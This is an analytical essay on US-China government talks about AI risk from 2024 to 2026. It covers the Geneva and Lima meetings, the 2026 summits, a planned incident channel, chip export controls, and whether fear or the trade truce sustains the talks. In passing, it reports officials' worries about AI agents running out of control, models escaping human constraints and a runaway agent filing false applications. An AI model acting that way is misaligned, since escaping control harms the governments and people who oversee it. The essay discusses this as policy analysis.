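In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, their newest direct line. Neither government appears to have announced that it is open, so nobody can yet study how they use it. But they have met about AI several times since 2024, and each has usually published its own account. These accounts do not always match, but they are the best public evidence of how far the two countries can cooperate on AI risk.

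### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024) that both sides called the meeting "constructive". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or rules. The delegations were badly matched. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. China also used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its technology, so the dispute over chips has been part of the AI talks from the start.

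That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their official summaries, which makes it the clearest AI commitment the two countries share. It is also very narrow, since an AI system could still sort the radar data a president sees before deciding. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines both sides could accept. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the early talks modest.

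The official dialogue then lapsed. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was still calling for its revival at Davos in January 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

### Three summits in 2026

The subject came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but it did not mention a protocol.

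Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first talks under this agreement in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent said that they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents, and that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報, reports that his examples were agents that run out of control and non-state groups. The two governments can discuss both risks without accusing each other.

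Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September each government published a list of results. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its main points on AI. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

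| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term it said both leaders had agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, on risks and benefits | China-U.S. AI Dialogue, on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

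The two versions are close enough to show that there was a real agreement. They differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The American text calls it superintelligence, but this is probably branding, since the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, including in the title of a rule about chips. China has not adopted the term. Xinhua's English report of the leaders' next meeting used "super intelligence" for what Trump said and "artificial intelligence" for what Xi said. Interpreters can manage the difference, but an official who took the American text literally might think that it did not cover an escaped agent of ordinary ability. It would therefore be safer for any document that defines an incident to use one term.

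The two sides disagree more about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the lists came out, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, and called the dialogue "integral" to a wider relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Wang Yi, the foreign minister, named another purpose, saying that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

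Trump and Xi also spoke differently about AI. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always develop under human control. Bessent had already proposed to China a system of AI incident alerts. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts that proposal with Trump's public rejection of controls on AI and sees an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy do not fully match.

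During the same visit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### What the governments have not made public

The published texts show that the two countries want a channel for incidents, but they do not define an incident. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was not publicly known which events would be serious enough to prompt notice or what kind of notice each side would give. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify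 who would staff the channel or what the recipient of a warning should do. Researchers have proposed answers to all of these questions, but neither government has said which, if any, it accepts.

A Chinese account suggests that the negotiators simply ran out of time. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, quotes somebody involved on the Chinese side as saying that the September schedule was very tight and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The article lists what they would need to settle:

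- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if a government fails to report

The last item, a penalty for silence, goes further than anything Washington has said in public. Bessent talks about prompt alerts and shared good practice, which a government could provide or withhold as it liked. A penalty would make reporting through the channel closer to a binding obligation. Beijing would also need a way to prove that Washington had known about an incident and kept quiet. The account is not an official negotiating position, though, and China may never have raised the point with the Americans.

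It is also unclear whether the November round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he expected consultations on superintelligence during the summit. By 17 November neither government had announced a separate date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the leaders met, still described the next exchange as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a separate round since.

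Perhaps officials met quietly, or the two governments decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was enough. Which of these happened matters because the unsettled questions are technical. Two presidents can endorse incident reporting in principle, but officials would have to decide whether, for example, 300 false licence applications filed by a runaway AI agent count as a serious incident.

### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

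Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' report, carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains three versions of it in his words:

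- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These versions would forbid different things. Suppose an officer orders a thousand drones into the air, and the drones choose and attack their own targets for six hours. The third version allows this because the officer launched the operation. The second might not, since the drones are acting alone in what is surely a major action. The first would require a person to take part in every decision to fire, which neither military is likely to accept for weapons meant to work when radio links fail. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have meant to draw such distinctions, but without an agreed text, no more precise wording is available.

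China's readout does not confirm any of the three versions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This general statement is close to what he had said in Washington in September, and the readout does not apply it to military decisions. The readout does not contradict Bessent either. Xi may have agreed to something in the meeting that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a commitment about war.

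After Lima, both governments published the promise on nuclear weapons, so either could quote it to the other. If a Chinese drone attacked a ship in 2027 without a human decision, Washington could cite only Bessent's recollection of the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI. Nine days after Trump and Xi met, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

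### A new chip rule in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that closed a gap in its export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent them in data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, the operator of such a data centre needs a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many shipments to American companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

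The US Treasury, which Bessent runs, leads the AI talks with China and also helped write the new restrictions on China's access to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

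Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating on AI risk. He told CNBC that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on military AI. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. In May he had gone further, saying that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead. If he is right, tighter controls should make China keener to talk.

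Others expect the opposite. In Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group argues that a strategy of publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. China might well be interested, since easier access to chips was one of Xi's main requests in September. But cooperation on safety given in exchange for chips would probably end if a later administration cut them off.

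The prediction that tighter controls would wreck the talks has not come true so far. According to scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memorandum issued before the Beijing summit accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. The leaders still agreed on a dialogue. In November they met on the day the chip rule took effect, and both brought up AI. China may have minded the controls less than it would have a few years ago. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chips.

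Trump's dislike of regulation also limits the talks. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". An incident channel is compatible with that position, because a government would only have to pass on what it knows. Common testing before release would be more difficult, because the United States can hardly promise China that every American frontier model will pass a certain test when its own testing framework is voluntary. China already requires its companies to report incidents, so an equal exchange would require more change to American law than to Chinese law.

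### Is it fear that keeps them talking?

One explanation for this year's agreements is that both governments now fear the same things. The Mythos model arrived in April 2026, and the leaders discussed AI at their summit in May. Just before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Trump was right to put AI on the agenda, because current models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades and Chinese models would soon have similar abilities. A criminal could misuse either country's models anywhere. Bessent had already warned American banks to prepare for large-scale attacks using AI.

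Chinese officials have voiced the same worry. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning AI that rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Tsinghua CISS sees a similar change among AI developers, citing Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. The centre has also warned that other states could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation, which would leave both countries worse off.

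These are good reasons to talk, but fear of a rival's models can also be a reason to race. Zhou Hongyi called Mythos a cyber nuclear weapon and concluded that China needed one too. The Qiushi essay shows what the Party is willing to print. It appeared about six months after the two leaders agreed on a dialogue, so it cannot have caused that decision, but it may be a sign that officials want support at home for going further.

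The slow progress is also some evidence against this explanation, since two governments that were badly frightened of a runaway agent would presumably exchange contact details quickly. Six months passed between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits, and the two governments have still not published a threshold or named the offices responsible. They may have settled more in private. Asia Society expects the whole process to take at least one to two years.

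### Or is it the trade truce?

The other explanation is that AI is a minor item in an economic bargain, handled by trade negotiators. Xinhua's report of the New York talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), put AI in the headline but gave it only one short sentence at the end of an account of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). China's list of September results placed the AI dialogue after tariff cuts and drug enforcement and just before the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta.

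If this explanation is correct, the AI talks are only as secure as the tariff truce of autumn 2025, which was due to end on 10 November 2026. China's September list included an extension, but Reuters reported after Shenzhen that the truce's future and the final details of the planned tariff cuts seemed to depend on the next meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

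However, the choice of negotiators is weaker evidence than it looks. Scholars at Fudan University suggest that the trade teams were chosen because, after many rounds of consultations, they have the most regular and reliable line between the two governments. People who want to discuss an urgent danger will use that line. The same scholars expect the choice to pull the AI talks towards export controls and other trade questions, which would make the talks more dependent on the truce over time, even if they did not start that way.

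The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. The new fear of AI seems to have put the subject on the agenda of meetings that the truce made possible. Trump and Xi settled the truce when they met in South Korea in October 2025, but they did not set up an AI dialogue until seven months later, after Mythos, so the truce alone was not enough to start the talks. But Trump had planned the Beijing visit long before anyone had heard of Mythos, and it is hard to imagine the two governments creating a new dialogue in the middle of a tariff war.

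That still leaves open whether the talks could now survive without the truce. Let $f$ be the value a government places on the AI talks for the accidents and misuse they might prevent, $t$ their value as part of good relations more generally, and $c$ the political cost of being seen to cooperate with a rival. The government will keep talking as long as

$$f + t > c$$

On the first explanation, $f$ alone is greater than $c$, while on the second it takes $f$ and $t$ together to exceed $c$. Both explanations predict that the talks will continue while the truce lasts, so their survival so far is little evidence for one over the other. If the truce collapses, $t$ disappears, and $c$ probably rises because each leader will want to look tough.

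Either government can end the talks, so $f$ has to exceed $c$ for both. This looks less certain for China. Bessent describes cooperation on AI risk as separate from the rivalry, while Guo ties the dialogue to the whole relationship, and China has stopped official contacts before to show anger over other issues. Support in the United States may not be deep either. Semafor found that even Americans who saw value in the talks were wary of trusting China, and others thought a dialogue could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines, so a change of party in Washington would not obviously settle it.

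### What would tell the two explanations apart

The most useful events are ones in which trade relations and AI relations move in different directions.

| Event | If shared fear sustains the talks | If the truce sustains them |
|---|---|---|
| The truce breaks down and tariffs rise | The next AI exchange goes ahead, perhaps at a lower level | One side cancels or postpones it |
| The truce lasts, but the quarrel over chips continues | Officials agree on thresholds, staff and a standard form | The leaders repeat general statements, and little else happens |
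| An AI agent from one country gets into the other's systems during a dispute | The government responsible sends a notice and the other replies | Silence, or a public accusation |
| A crisis over Taiwan | Technical contacts continue | China suspends them with the rest |
| Washington offers better chips | Little change in the AI talks | China becomes much more forthcoming |

The first row would be the best test. An observer might think the two explanations equally likely, and estimate that after a breakdown in trade the next AI exchange has a 70 per cent chance of going ahead if fear sustains the talks and a 20 per cent chance if the truce does. The observer's confidence in the fear explanation should then rise to about 78 per cent if the exchange goes ahead and fall to 27 per cent if one side cancels it. If the truce is still in force and the chances are instead 90 and 80 per cent, a meeting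 raises that confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent. These figures are guesses, but on any plausible figures, meetings held in good times are weak evidence.

Some of the other signs are easy to misread. Slow progress on definitions might mean that nobody cares, or that the two bureaucracies are finding the work as hard as Asia Society expects. Silence after an incident might mean only that the company responsible had not noticed it. The incident channel could also keep working while the dialogue was suspended, just as Washington and Moscow kept their hotline through the worst periods of the Cold War, so observers should follow the two separately. The channel is by nature less tied to trade, because a warning about an escaped AI agent is useful to the recipient even during a trade dispute.

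The Miami summit will give some early evidence, even if the truce survives it. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, American planners had stripped down the G20's agenda by the summer and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The AI dialogue will be more likely to outlast the trade teams that now run it if that plan sets separate dates for the talks and puts technical agencies in charge. China could also publish its own version of the understanding on military decisions, which would carry little risk if Xi did agree to what Bessent described.
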